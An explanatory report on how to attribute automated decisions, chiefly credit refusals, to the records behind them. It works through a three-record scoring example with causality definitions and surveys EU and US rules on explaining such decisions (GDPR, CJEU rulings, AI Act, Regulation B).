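# Attributing an Automated Decision to the Data It Relied On

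## What does it mean to say that a record drove a decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes, or that an employee makes by following the system's recommendation. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and public agencies to award or stop benefits. The *affected person*, whom the decision is about, may want to know which piece of stored information led to the result. Attribution methods are meant to answer this question by tracing the system's output back to the data behind it. Different methods can give different answers about the same decision, partly because the question has more than one meaning.

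Consumer credit is the natural example, since lenders have scored people for decades. FICO's *Introduction to Credit Scoring* dates the company's first work on credit risk scores to the 1950s, and most large American lenders now use such scores.

### From records to a refusal

A *record* is one stored item about a person, such as a missed payment, a court judgment or a card balance. In the United States, the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion hold such records on most adults. Lenders report accounts to the bureaus, which add bankruptcies from the courts and unpaid debts from collection agencies.

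A scoring model rarely uses records directly. A program first turns them into *features*, which are values computed from one or more records. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (2020) lists the features in a dataset that FICO released for a public challenge on explaining machine learning. One applicant in the dataset has 23 credit accounts and a clean payment history on 83% of them. Another feature, "Max Delinquency/Public Records in the Last 12 Months", reflects only the worst item from that year. Deleting a milder item doesn't change its value, nor does deleting one of two items that tie for worst.

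The model then turns the features into a *score*. A person may have written the model by hand as a table of points, or a learning algorithm may have fitted it to past cases. Finally, the *decision-maker*, the organisation that uses the system and answers for the decision, compares the score with a *threshold*, which can differ between lenders. In FICO's example, one lender keeps its lowest interest rates for scores above 730 and another for scores above 760, so a person with a score of 745 qualifies for the lowest rates at the first lender but not at the second, even though the file and score are the same.

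Further steps can come between a model's score and the decision. A lender may weigh the estimated risk of default against the interest it would earn, and so lend to a fairly risky applicant at a high rate. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use this case to argue that explaining a model's score is a different task from explaining the decision that follows from it.

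The whole sequence fits in one line of notation, which Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, write as

$$\hat{d}(\tilde{x}) = 1 \text{ if } \hat{p}(\tilde{x}) > \tau, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ stands for the feature values on file, $\hat{p}$ for the model's estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay, $\tau$ for the threshold and $\hat{d}$ for the decision, with 1 meaning a loan. The values on file may differ from the person's true values $x$, and the model's estimate may differ from the true probability $p$. A refusal can therefore be wrong because of bad data or a bad model, and no one can tell which from the refusal alone.

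Different organisations may also carry out different steps. A bureau stores the records, FICO supplies the scoring formula, and the lender picks the threshold. FICO says that it does not store personal data or determine whether a credit file is accurate. The lender that sends the refusal may therefore find it hard to identify which record led to it.

### Three kinds of data

An automated decision depends on the affected person's own records and on *training examples*, the past cases (usually other people's) from which the model learned. If a missed payment lowers an applicant's score by sixty points, that is because of how earlier borrowers with missed payments behaved. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways to explain the same output $f(x)$. Feature attribution gives a number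 $\phi_i(x)$ to each input feature, and data attribution gives a number $\psi_j(x)$ to each training example. They argue that the techniques are closely related, since both often work by removing something and observing the output. But testing an input means changing it and rerunning the trained model, while testing a training example means deleting it and retraining the model from scratch, or estimating the result of doing so.

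The difference matters in practice to the applicant because she can dispute a missed payment in her own bureau file, but can hardly dispute a loan that a stranger defaulted on years ago. She would not normally know that the stranger's loan existed.

Documents are the third kind. A language model, a system that takes in text and produces text, can read a reference letter, a caseworker's notes or a lending policy at the moment of decision, without the text first being reduced to a fixed list of features. Credit systems have begun to use documents alongside the score. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit-risk assessment, combines a scoring model with a search component that returns the relevant sections of a lending policy, each with its source. An assessment made with such a system could depend as much on a clause of the policy as on anything the applicant did.

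The same item can have more than one of these roles. A bank may score a former customer with a model trained partly on her own record, and a court judgment may enter one system as a number and another as a scanned page. Saying that a decision relied on the judgment is therefore not very informative unless one also specifies the role it had.

### An applicant with three records

Suppose a lender holds three records on an applicant. Record A is a payment she missed. Record B is an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone else with the same name. Record C shows a credit card near its limit. The model starts everyone at 700 points. It subtracts 60 if the file contains any adverse marks, however many there are, and A and B are both adverse marks. It subtracts another 30 for C. The applicant scores 700 − 60 − 30 = 610. The lender requires 650, so it refuses her.

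Record B is realistic. *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), a paper from the National Consumer Law Center, an American advocacy group, describes "mixed files", in which one person's report contains debts belonging to someone with a similar name and Social Security number. It reports that the credit bureaus accept a match on seven of the number's nine digits.

With only three records, one can delete every combination and work out the result:

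| Records removed | Any adverse mark left? | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | 610 | refusal |
| A | yes | 610 | refusal |
| B | yes | 610 | refusal |
| C | yes | 640 | refusal |
| A and C | yes | 640 | refusal |
| B and C | yes | 640 | refusal |
| A and B | no | 670 | acceptance |
| A, B and C | no | 700 | acceptance |

Record C has no effect on whether the lender refuses. The lender refuses if A or B is present and accepts if both are absent, whether or not C is there. Yet if we delete records one at a time and measure the effect on the score, C appears to have driven the refusal, because deleting it adds 30 points while deleting only A or only B changes nothing.

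Fernández-Loría and colleagues give an algebraic example of the same problem. Their system's decision is yes when the score reaches 1, and the score is $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$, where each input is 1 if present and 0 if absent. With all three present, the score is 22. Shapley values average an input's effect on the score over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. They give $A_3$ a weight of 10 and the other two 6 each. $A_3$ has the largest weight but never changes the decision, because it adds nothing unless $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those is already enough for a yes.

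Under the "but-for" test, a record drove the refusal if the lender would have accepted the applicant without it. This test fails here because removing any single record would not have changed the decision, which would imply that nothing on file caused the refusal. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, notes that courts use the test and that it is well known to break down.

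Philosophers and lawyers call this pattern *overdetermination*. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the usual definition, two or more distinct sets of causes that each suffice for the outcome, and notes that no member of these sets is then a but-for cause. The standard example is a person hit at the same moment by two bullets, either of which would have been fatal. Credit files routinely produce milder cases. When several car lenders check an applicant's report within a typical shopping period, FICO generally counts the checks as one, so deleting any one of them would not change the score.

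Halpern gives the example of a forest fire where a match was dropped and lightning struck, and either alone would have started the fire. Under the older versions of the definition that he and Judea Pearl developed, the match and the lightning are each a cause. Under his modified version, the cause is the pair, and each member is only "part of a cause", because both would have to change to prevent the fire. When the modified definition is applied to the applicant's records, A and B together are the cause of the refusal, and C is no part of it. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and that the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

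*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) defines an item's degree of responsibility for an outcome as $1/(N+1)$, where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that item. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters has a degree of 1. In the applicant's case, A becomes decisive only after B is deleted, and B only after A is deleted, so each has a degree of 1/2, while C has a degree of 0.

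A third reading of the question asks for the smallest set of records whose removal flips the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make this exact. Let $C(I)$ be the decision on a file $I$, and $I'(E)$ the same file after one has neutralised the items in a set $E$. Then $E$ explains the decision if

$$C(I'(E)) \neq C(I), \quad \text{and} \quad C(I'(E')) = C(I) \text{ for every smaller set } E' \text{ inside } E.$$

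The first condition requires that neutralising the set changes the decision, and the second that the set contains no unnecessary records. Removing A, B and C together also gets the applicant her loan, but removing C is unnecessary, and {A, B} is the only set that satisfies both conditions. Some decisions have more than one such set. The same paper describes a card payment that a fraud system flags because it was made abroad and at a casino. Changing either fact would clear the payment, so each is an explanation by itself. Neutralising a record can mean deleting it, but most models need a value for every feature. One then has to choose a substitute, such as the population average, and a different substitute can give a different set.

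The three readings conflict most awkwardly over record B, the false one. Removing B alone leaves the applicant's score at 610, and B was not necessary for the refusal, yet while B stays, removing other records cannot get her the loan. The lender may call the error harmless, which is true today, but once A is old enough to leave the file, B alone will be enough for her to be refused.

Correcting a real credit report also doesn't always change the score or the lending outcome. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a nationally representative sample of consumers check their credit reports and dispute the errors, and compared their scores before and after. For 20% of consumers, a bureau changed at least one report. The score moved for 13%, and only 5% had errors that might have affected whether they got credit or on what terms. That study is more than a decade old, though NCLC cites surveys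 from 2021 and 2024 with similar error rates. A single record can also change a score a lot. ProPublica (2026) reported that the score of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant, fell by roughly 85 points because of her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan. Even then, the loan would prevent her from getting a mortgage only if the lender's threshold lay within those 85 points.

### What removal cannot settle

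Suppose the lender's program reads records in order of date and stops at the first adverse mark. It finds A, takes off 60 points and never opens B. The table above stays the same, but most people would say that A caused the refusal and B did not. This is *preemption*, in which two routes could each have produced the outcome but one stopped the other from doing so. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) distinguishes it from overdetermination. Halpern's modified definition gives the intuitive answer if we add variables for which record the program used. If we hold fixed that the program did not use B and then remove A, the refusal disappears. Finding out which record the program used requires looking at the code or a log of what it read, because deleting records and watching the result would not show this.

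The verdict also depends on how finely one describes the system. Halpern insists that one thing is a cause of another only relative to a model, and that two closely related models can give different verdicts. If the applicant's case is described in terms of features, "any adverse mark" is a single feature. Switching it to "no" gives 670 points and a loan, so it is a but-for cause. The outcome is overdetermined only at the level of individual records, which is also where the mistake is.

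### Four tests for an answer

An answer to "which record drove the decision?" can fail in several unrelated ways, and a method that avoids one may still fail in another. Four questions distinguish these failures.

1. Is the answer faithful to the model? *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually did. "We refused you because your card is near its limit" fails, since C never affected the outcome. The standard concerns the system and not the world: as Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, changing an input shows what makes the system decide as it does, and need not show anything about why people default. An answer that names B can be perfectly faithful although B is false.

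2. Does it reach the level of records? "There is an adverse mark on your file" is faithful, and it leaves the applicant unaware that there are two marks and that one belongs to someone else.

3. Can the person use it? Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a system that warns a man of a high risk of heart attack and explains that it would not have done so if he were female. The explanation is true and as short as can be, and he can do nothing with it. What counts as useful depends on the aim. Someone who wants to correct a record needs to know about B, while someone who wants a loan next year needs to know that correcting B will not be enough.

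4. Can anyone check it? In principle this is easier for software than for forest fires, because one can change the input and run the system again. In practice the decision-maker controls the system. Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, under which an affected person could submit a limited number of alternative inputs and see what the model returns. With access of that kind down to the level of records, the applicant could draw up the table for herself. Whether the bill is hers is a separate matter, which no amount of querying the model will settle. Sheppard sent the bureaus documents showing that the loan was not hers, and according to ProPublica all three replied that they had verified the debt.

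## What must an affected person in the European Union be told?

If the applicant with the three records lived in the European Union, the main law she could rely on would be the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It would entitle her to an explanation of how a lender or credit agency used her data to reach the refusal. Lawyers disputed this right for years until the EU's highest court confirmed it in February 2025. The court gave much less guidance on how to tell whether an explanation is true.

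### The wording of the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the affected person is the "data subject", and the "controller" is the organisation that decides why and how to process her data. The controller is often the decision-maker, but it can also be a credit agency that only supplies a score.

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Article 22(2) makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires safeguards. These include at least the right to have a human intervene, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision, but Article 22(3) doesn't list a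 right to an explanation.

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law and give its reasons. Recital 71 lists the same safeguards as Article 22(3) and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". One of its two examples of such a decision is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Under Article 13 a controller must inform people when it collects data from them, and under Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, as credit agencies do. Article 15 lets people ask for information. If a controller makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, all three articles require it to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and envisaged consequences of the processing. Article 15 also entitles a person to a copy of her data, from which the applicant could discover that someone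 else's phone bill is on her file.

### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2016, two years before the GDPR applied, Goodman and Flaxman wrote that it would in effect create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm had made a decision about them. They were writing mainly for machine learning researchers, and the phrase spread quickly.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right exists in the GDPR. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it reached a particular decision, and looked for a binding requirement to explain particular decisions. Recital 71 mentions such an explanation, but recitals help courts interpret the articles and do not create duties. Article 22(3) is binding but does not mention explanation. They took the omission to be deliberate, because the European Parliament's earlier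 draft had included explanation among the binding safeguards and the final text moved it to the recital.

The GDPR requires controllers to tell people about the "logic involved" in automated decisions. Controllers must give the information in Articles 13 and 14 around the time they obtain the data, usually before any decision exists, so they can only describe the system in general. A person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, but that article uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, so Wachter and colleagues read it as also requiring only a general description. They called this a right to be informed.

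On this reading, the lender could send every applicant the same accurate description of its points table, and our applicant still wouldn't learn which marks had counted against her.

Selbst and Powles (2017) disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, anyone who has its full logic and the applicant's data can work out her result, so a good enough account of the system already explains the decision. They also argued that whether information is "meaningful" depends on what it lets a person do, and that it should at least let her exercise her rights under the GDPR. Malgieri and Comandé (2017) reached a similar conclusion by reading the GDPR's articles together. They argued for a right to "legibility", under which a person can obtain the information and understand it without help. They also rejected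 a narrow reading of "solely", under which a lender could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends.

Edwards and Veale (2017) doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed. They argued that most people lack both the time and the expertise to use an explanation, and that individual explanations are a poor way to detect harm to a group. They put more hope in duties that bind organisations from the start, such as impact assessments and certification. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by a team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, was more optimistic. The team recommended holding AI systems, for now, to the standard of explanation that the law already applies to humans, which they judged generally feasible technically, though sometimes onerous.

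Wachter and colleagues had the stronger argument on Article 22(3), whose text is hard to read any other way, but they were weaker on Article 15. If a person asks about a refusal after it has happened, it is odd to limit the reply to what the controller could have written before she applied. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, eventually held that Article 15 contains the right to an explanation.

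### Who owes the explanation: SCHUFA

The court first had to deal with the division of labour between credit agencies and lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held and delete entries that OQ said were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the data items and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

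If that argument had succeeded, Article 15(1)(h) would have been of little use to people with credit scores. The agency would not have had to explain its logic because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender could not have explained it because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan cases. The CJEU also held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

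The court didn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. A bank that treats the score as one factor among several can argue that the rule doesn't cover its decisions, and an applicant can't easily test that claim.

### What the explanation must contain: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the second case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

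In 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this was not enough. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna refused, on the ground that the agency had met its obligation, although the agency had sent her nothing further. She took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score;
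- the formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals would have been especially useful to the applicant in our example, because they would have shown that a second adverse mark carries no additional penalty.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the agency was to give her a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after her own. A check was needed because the information the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite.

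In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU answered questions from the Vienna court and held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result. The court reasoned mainly that people can't effectively use their right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it. It cited Recital 71 in support but based the right on Article 15, which is binding. The right therefore stands even though Wachter and colleagues were correct that the recital doesn't bind and that Article 22(3) omits explanation.

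The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach the specific result. The complexity of its system does not excuse it from this duty. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, since most people could not follow either.

The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used. A summary by the court's press office, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand "how they have been used". The summary is unofficial, and those words do not appear at the corresponding point in the English judgment. The difference matters little, because a controller can hardly explain the procedure it applied to her data without saying how it used them.

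The court also suggested that a national court could find it sufficient for the controller to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. The wording is permissive, so a controller may be able to comply in some other way.

The suggestion needs to be applied carefully when a refusal is overdetermined, as our applicant's was. A lender that varies only one record at a time will correctly report that none made a difference, and she could reasonably conclude that the phone bill didn't hurt her application. The judgment doesn't specify which variations a controller should try. It refers to "personal data", which could mean the individual records or the feature computed from them.

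CK had also asked, in effect, how she could know that the agency was telling the truth. The Vienna court asked the CJEU separately whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can determine that the decision was really based on it. The CJEU mostly addressed whether the data were correct, rather than whether the decision was based on them. It said a person can check that her data are correct through the general right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1). Because CK's good score contradicted the refusal, the CJEU held that she was entitled to see the profile used against her, if the agency had withheld it, and to an explanation of the difference. It did not adopt the expert's list or the comparison scores.

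A trade secret can still limit what an affected person is told, but it no longer justifies an automatic refusal. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it generally ruled out access when a trade secret was at stake. An official may therefore see the weights used in a score while the affected person receives only part of the explanation and has to trust the official's check.

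### A fine for automated decisions

In October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national regulators, published a notice titled *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority had found that Uber deactivated drivers' accounts by fully automated means. Uber deactivated accounts temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently for persistently low reviews. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated.

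The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which a human rights organisation took to the French regulator. The case then went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The incidents took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practices. It has appealed against the fine, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

According to the EDPB, Uber broke the prohibition in Article 22 and did not tell drivers enough about the automated decisions to satisfy Article 13. The authority did not fine Uber for answering a driver's request with an inaccurate explanation. The size of the fine is therefore useful for judging the risk of automating such decisions, but not much use for judging how good an explanation has to be.

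Earlier litigation by other Uber drivers was closer to that question. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), an article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes four drivers who challenged deactivations that followed automated fraud flags. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention, because it hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. In a related case, six drivers asked for their data and for information about matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. As in credit, the organisation held the evidence the drivers needed.

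### Three rights compared

The word "solely" is the main limit on Article 15(1)(h). If an employee at the bank reviews the applicant's file and has real freedom to disagree with the score, the bank's decision falls outside Article 22, and the bank may not have to explain the decision's logic. Some of these cases are covered by two newer laws, the AI Act, which is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. Member states had to turn the directive into national rules and apply them from 20 November 2026.

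| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system, with such effects, which the person believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights | A creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data |
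| Who must explain | The controller, which can be a credit agency | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | The lender |
| What to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision | The assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision |

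The directive's trigger is the easiest for a borrower to meet, because automated processing only has to be part of the assessment. She doesn't have to show that a human reviewer was a mere formality. She can also give the lender her point of view and ask it to review the assessment and the decision. But the duty falls on the lender, even if an agency calculated the score.

Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision. The high-risk systems in Annex III include many used in hiring, public benefits and credit scoring, and Article 86 can apply even where a human made the final decision with the system's help. Its requirements are vaguer. An employer could give "experience and test results" as the main elements of a rejection without identifying any item of data. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

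The starting date of Article 86 is puzzling. Formally, it is still 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the AI Act. The rules on classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the duties of the organisations that provide or use them now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendments skip from Article 77 to Article 95, so its wording and date are unchanged.

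In practice, Article 86 may have been delayed a long way. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is among those the EU postponed. Under a transitional clause, if a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the new date, the AI Act as a whole binds its operators only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring such systems into line. On the most natural reading, a bank that uses a scoring model today doesn't have to give an explanation under Article 86, and after December 2027 it still won't have to if it doesn't significantly change the model's design. The transitional clause makes it hard to sustain the argument that the European Parliament and Council must have meant Article 86 to have some effect in the meantime because they postponed other sections but not this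 one.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI part became the regulation that postponed the high-risk rules, while the data protection part is still under negotiation.

EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's version would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. A company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. The Commission would also amend Article 12(5), which governs when a controller may refuse or charge for a request, to make it easier for controllers to reject access requests as abusive or excessive.

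Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position against the deactivated drivers. An employer could also resist an access request by arguing that the worker was seeking evidence for an employment dispute, not exercising data protection rights. That would undercut the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the court treated the explanation as a means of contesting the decision. A trade union institute is not neutral on this issue, but the amendments directly concern such requests.

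The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, has been more cautious than the Commission. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council compromise appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft, described in the Agence Europe report *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, also restated the individual's right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. Under that draft, the Commission's proposed exemption from the Article 13 duty to inform would not cover employment or dealings with public authorities.

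The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Talks between the institutions can't begin until Parliament has a position too, which Cornelißen expects in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). In March, national leaders had called for agreement by the end of 2026 (Council of the EU, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament*, June 2026 draft). Until the institutions agree, Articles 12, 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

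### What the law leaves undefined

None of these laws sets a standard for how faithful an explanation must be to the model. The closest is the phrase "actually applied" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which seems to rule out an invented explanation, and probably one that describes a different model from the one in use. But many explanation methods approximate a complex model with a simpler one, or estimate each feature's contribution from a sample of altered inputs. Their results can be only roughly right, or right for most people but wrong for the person who asked. The CJEU did not say how much error is acceptable or how a controller should measure it.

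Researchers have tried to fill the gap from the technical side. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026), for example, ranks explanation methods by their potential to satisfy the AI Act. It matches desirable properties from the research literature to duties that a legal expert extracted from the Act. The ranking is useful to a company choosing a method, but a court has no obligation to accept the properties it is based on.

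In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) derived requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. They found that each area requires different properties, and that existing explanation methods don't fully meet the requirements. The methods fall short most in correctness, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness, and in telling the user how certain an explanation is.

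In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed legal experts explanations that these methods had produced for a credit decision, and asked for their views under the GDPR. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and short of information. A lender that simplifies its explanation to make it easier to understand may well make it less informative, and the CJEU's demand for a concise account adds to the pressure to leave things out.

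*An Uninterpretable Right* takes the most pessimistic view, that explanation rights reassure people while hiding a deep mismatch between legal reasoning and machine reasoning. That seems too strong for a points table like the one used to refuse our applicant, where anyone with access can trace every deduction. Even there, the law doesn't settle what she must be told. A court could find that an accurate list of deductions satisfies Article 15, although she wouldn't learn from it that the phone bill and the missed payment had to go together.

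## What must a refused applicant be told in the United States and elsewhere?

American lenders had to explain refusals decades before the GDPR. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating, and in 1976 it added a duty to give refused applicants specific reasons. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, and the letter sent to the applicant is called an *adverse action notice*. The duty applies to every consumer credit decision, whether a person or a program made it, so American lawyers have not had to argue over whether a decision was "solely" automated, as the GDPR requires.

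### What counts as a reason

A lender must send a notice when it refuses an application, closes an account, worsens an account's terms or declines to raise a credit limit. For a new application, it must do so within 30 days after the application is complete. The lender can include its reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to get them. It cannot satisfy Regulation B by saying only that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

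The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that issues Regulation B, also publishes an official commentary on it. *Comment for 1002.9* requires that the reasons a lender gives "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This is a clearer requirement of faithfulness than anything in EU law. A lender that marked an applicant down for the age of her car must tell her so, even if she can't see what her car has to do with repaying a loan. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no number of reasons, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

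Some lenders decide in stages: a program scores the application, then an employee reviews it. The reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed, even if the other stage used the same facts. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and the employee then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. This rule deals sensibly with a simple kind of preemption, because if the program has already refused the application, the lender can't cite objections its employee would have raised.

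A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers anyone who acts against a person because of a credit report, including employers, landlords and insurers. Those who used a credit score must disclose it and the "key factors" that lowered it, generally no more than four. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender does not satisfy ECOA by listing these factors, because the reasons for a score can differ from the reasons for a decision. For the applicant with three records, the card near its limit is a key factor in her score but played no part in her refusal.

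### Picking reasons from a table of points

A *reason code* is a short standard phrase that a lender attaches to a feature in its scoring model. To choose which codes to send, the lender compares the applicant's points on each feature with a benchmark:

$$d_j = b_j - s_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the number of points she received for feature $j$, $b_j$ is the benchmark and $d_j$ is her shortfall. The lender reports the features with the largest shortfalls.

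The commentary names two acceptable benchmarks: the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, and the average for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that produces substantially similar results. One common alternative is to count the points lost against the maximum available. The commentary doesn't mention this method, so a lender may use it only if it meets that condition.

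The model that scored the applicant has only two features, "any adverse mark" (minus 60) and "card near its limit" (minus 30). She scored 610 and needed 650. The lowest possible passing score is 670, which people get if they have a card near its limit and no adverse mark. For the second benchmark, suppose that 20% of all applicants have an adverse mark and 40% have a card near its limit, so the average deduction is 12 points for each feature.

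| Benchmark | Shortfall for adverse mark | Shortfall for card | Features with a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants just above the threshold | 60 | 0 | Adverse mark |
| All applicants | 48 | 18 | Adverse mark, then card |
| Maximum points | 60 | 30 | Adverse mark, then card |

The first benchmark gives the right answer here because the card made no difference to the refusal. Under the other two, a lender that reports every shortfall would lead her to pay down the card needlessly. The lender could leave the card out because it was not a "principal" reason, but the commentary doesn't specify how large a shortfall must be to count as one.

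The first benchmark can mislead too. Suppose the threshold were 620. The applicant would still fail with 610, but she would pass if either feature changed. The people just above the threshold would be those with 640 points, who have an adverse mark but no problem with a card. Compared with them, she loses no points on the adverse mark and 30 on the card, so her notice would name only the card. Compared with all applicants, she would still lose the most points on the adverse mark. Two methods that the CFPB expressly accepts would therefore produce different main reasons for the same refusal, and neither notice would state that fixing either problem was enough.

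Whichever benchmark the lender picks, the notice only has to name the feature. The model scored "any adverse mark", so Regulation B does not require the notice to mention the stranger's phone bill. Congress had hoped the notice would do more. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) quotes a 1976 Senate report that said one purpose of the notice was to let people "rectify the mistake" when a lender had acted on misinformation. To do that, the applicant has to get her credit report, find the bill herself and dispute it.

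### Reason codes for machine-learning models

A machine-learning model has no table of points. The effect of a missed payment may depend on the applicant's income, the age of her accounts and dozens of other values. Lenders have mostly kept the old procedure, but in place of points they use a feature attribution method, often SHAP, to divide the gap between the applicant's score and a benchmark score among the features. They then rank the features that lowered her score and translate the top few into reason codes, often with one code for a group of related features. The choice of benchmark matters as much as it did for the scorecard, but the shares may now be estimates rather than exact values.

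The CFPB gave its interpretation of how the law applies to these models in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it concluded that ECOA does not permit lenders to use algorithms so complex that the lenders cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. It did not specify a test or how much error is acceptable.

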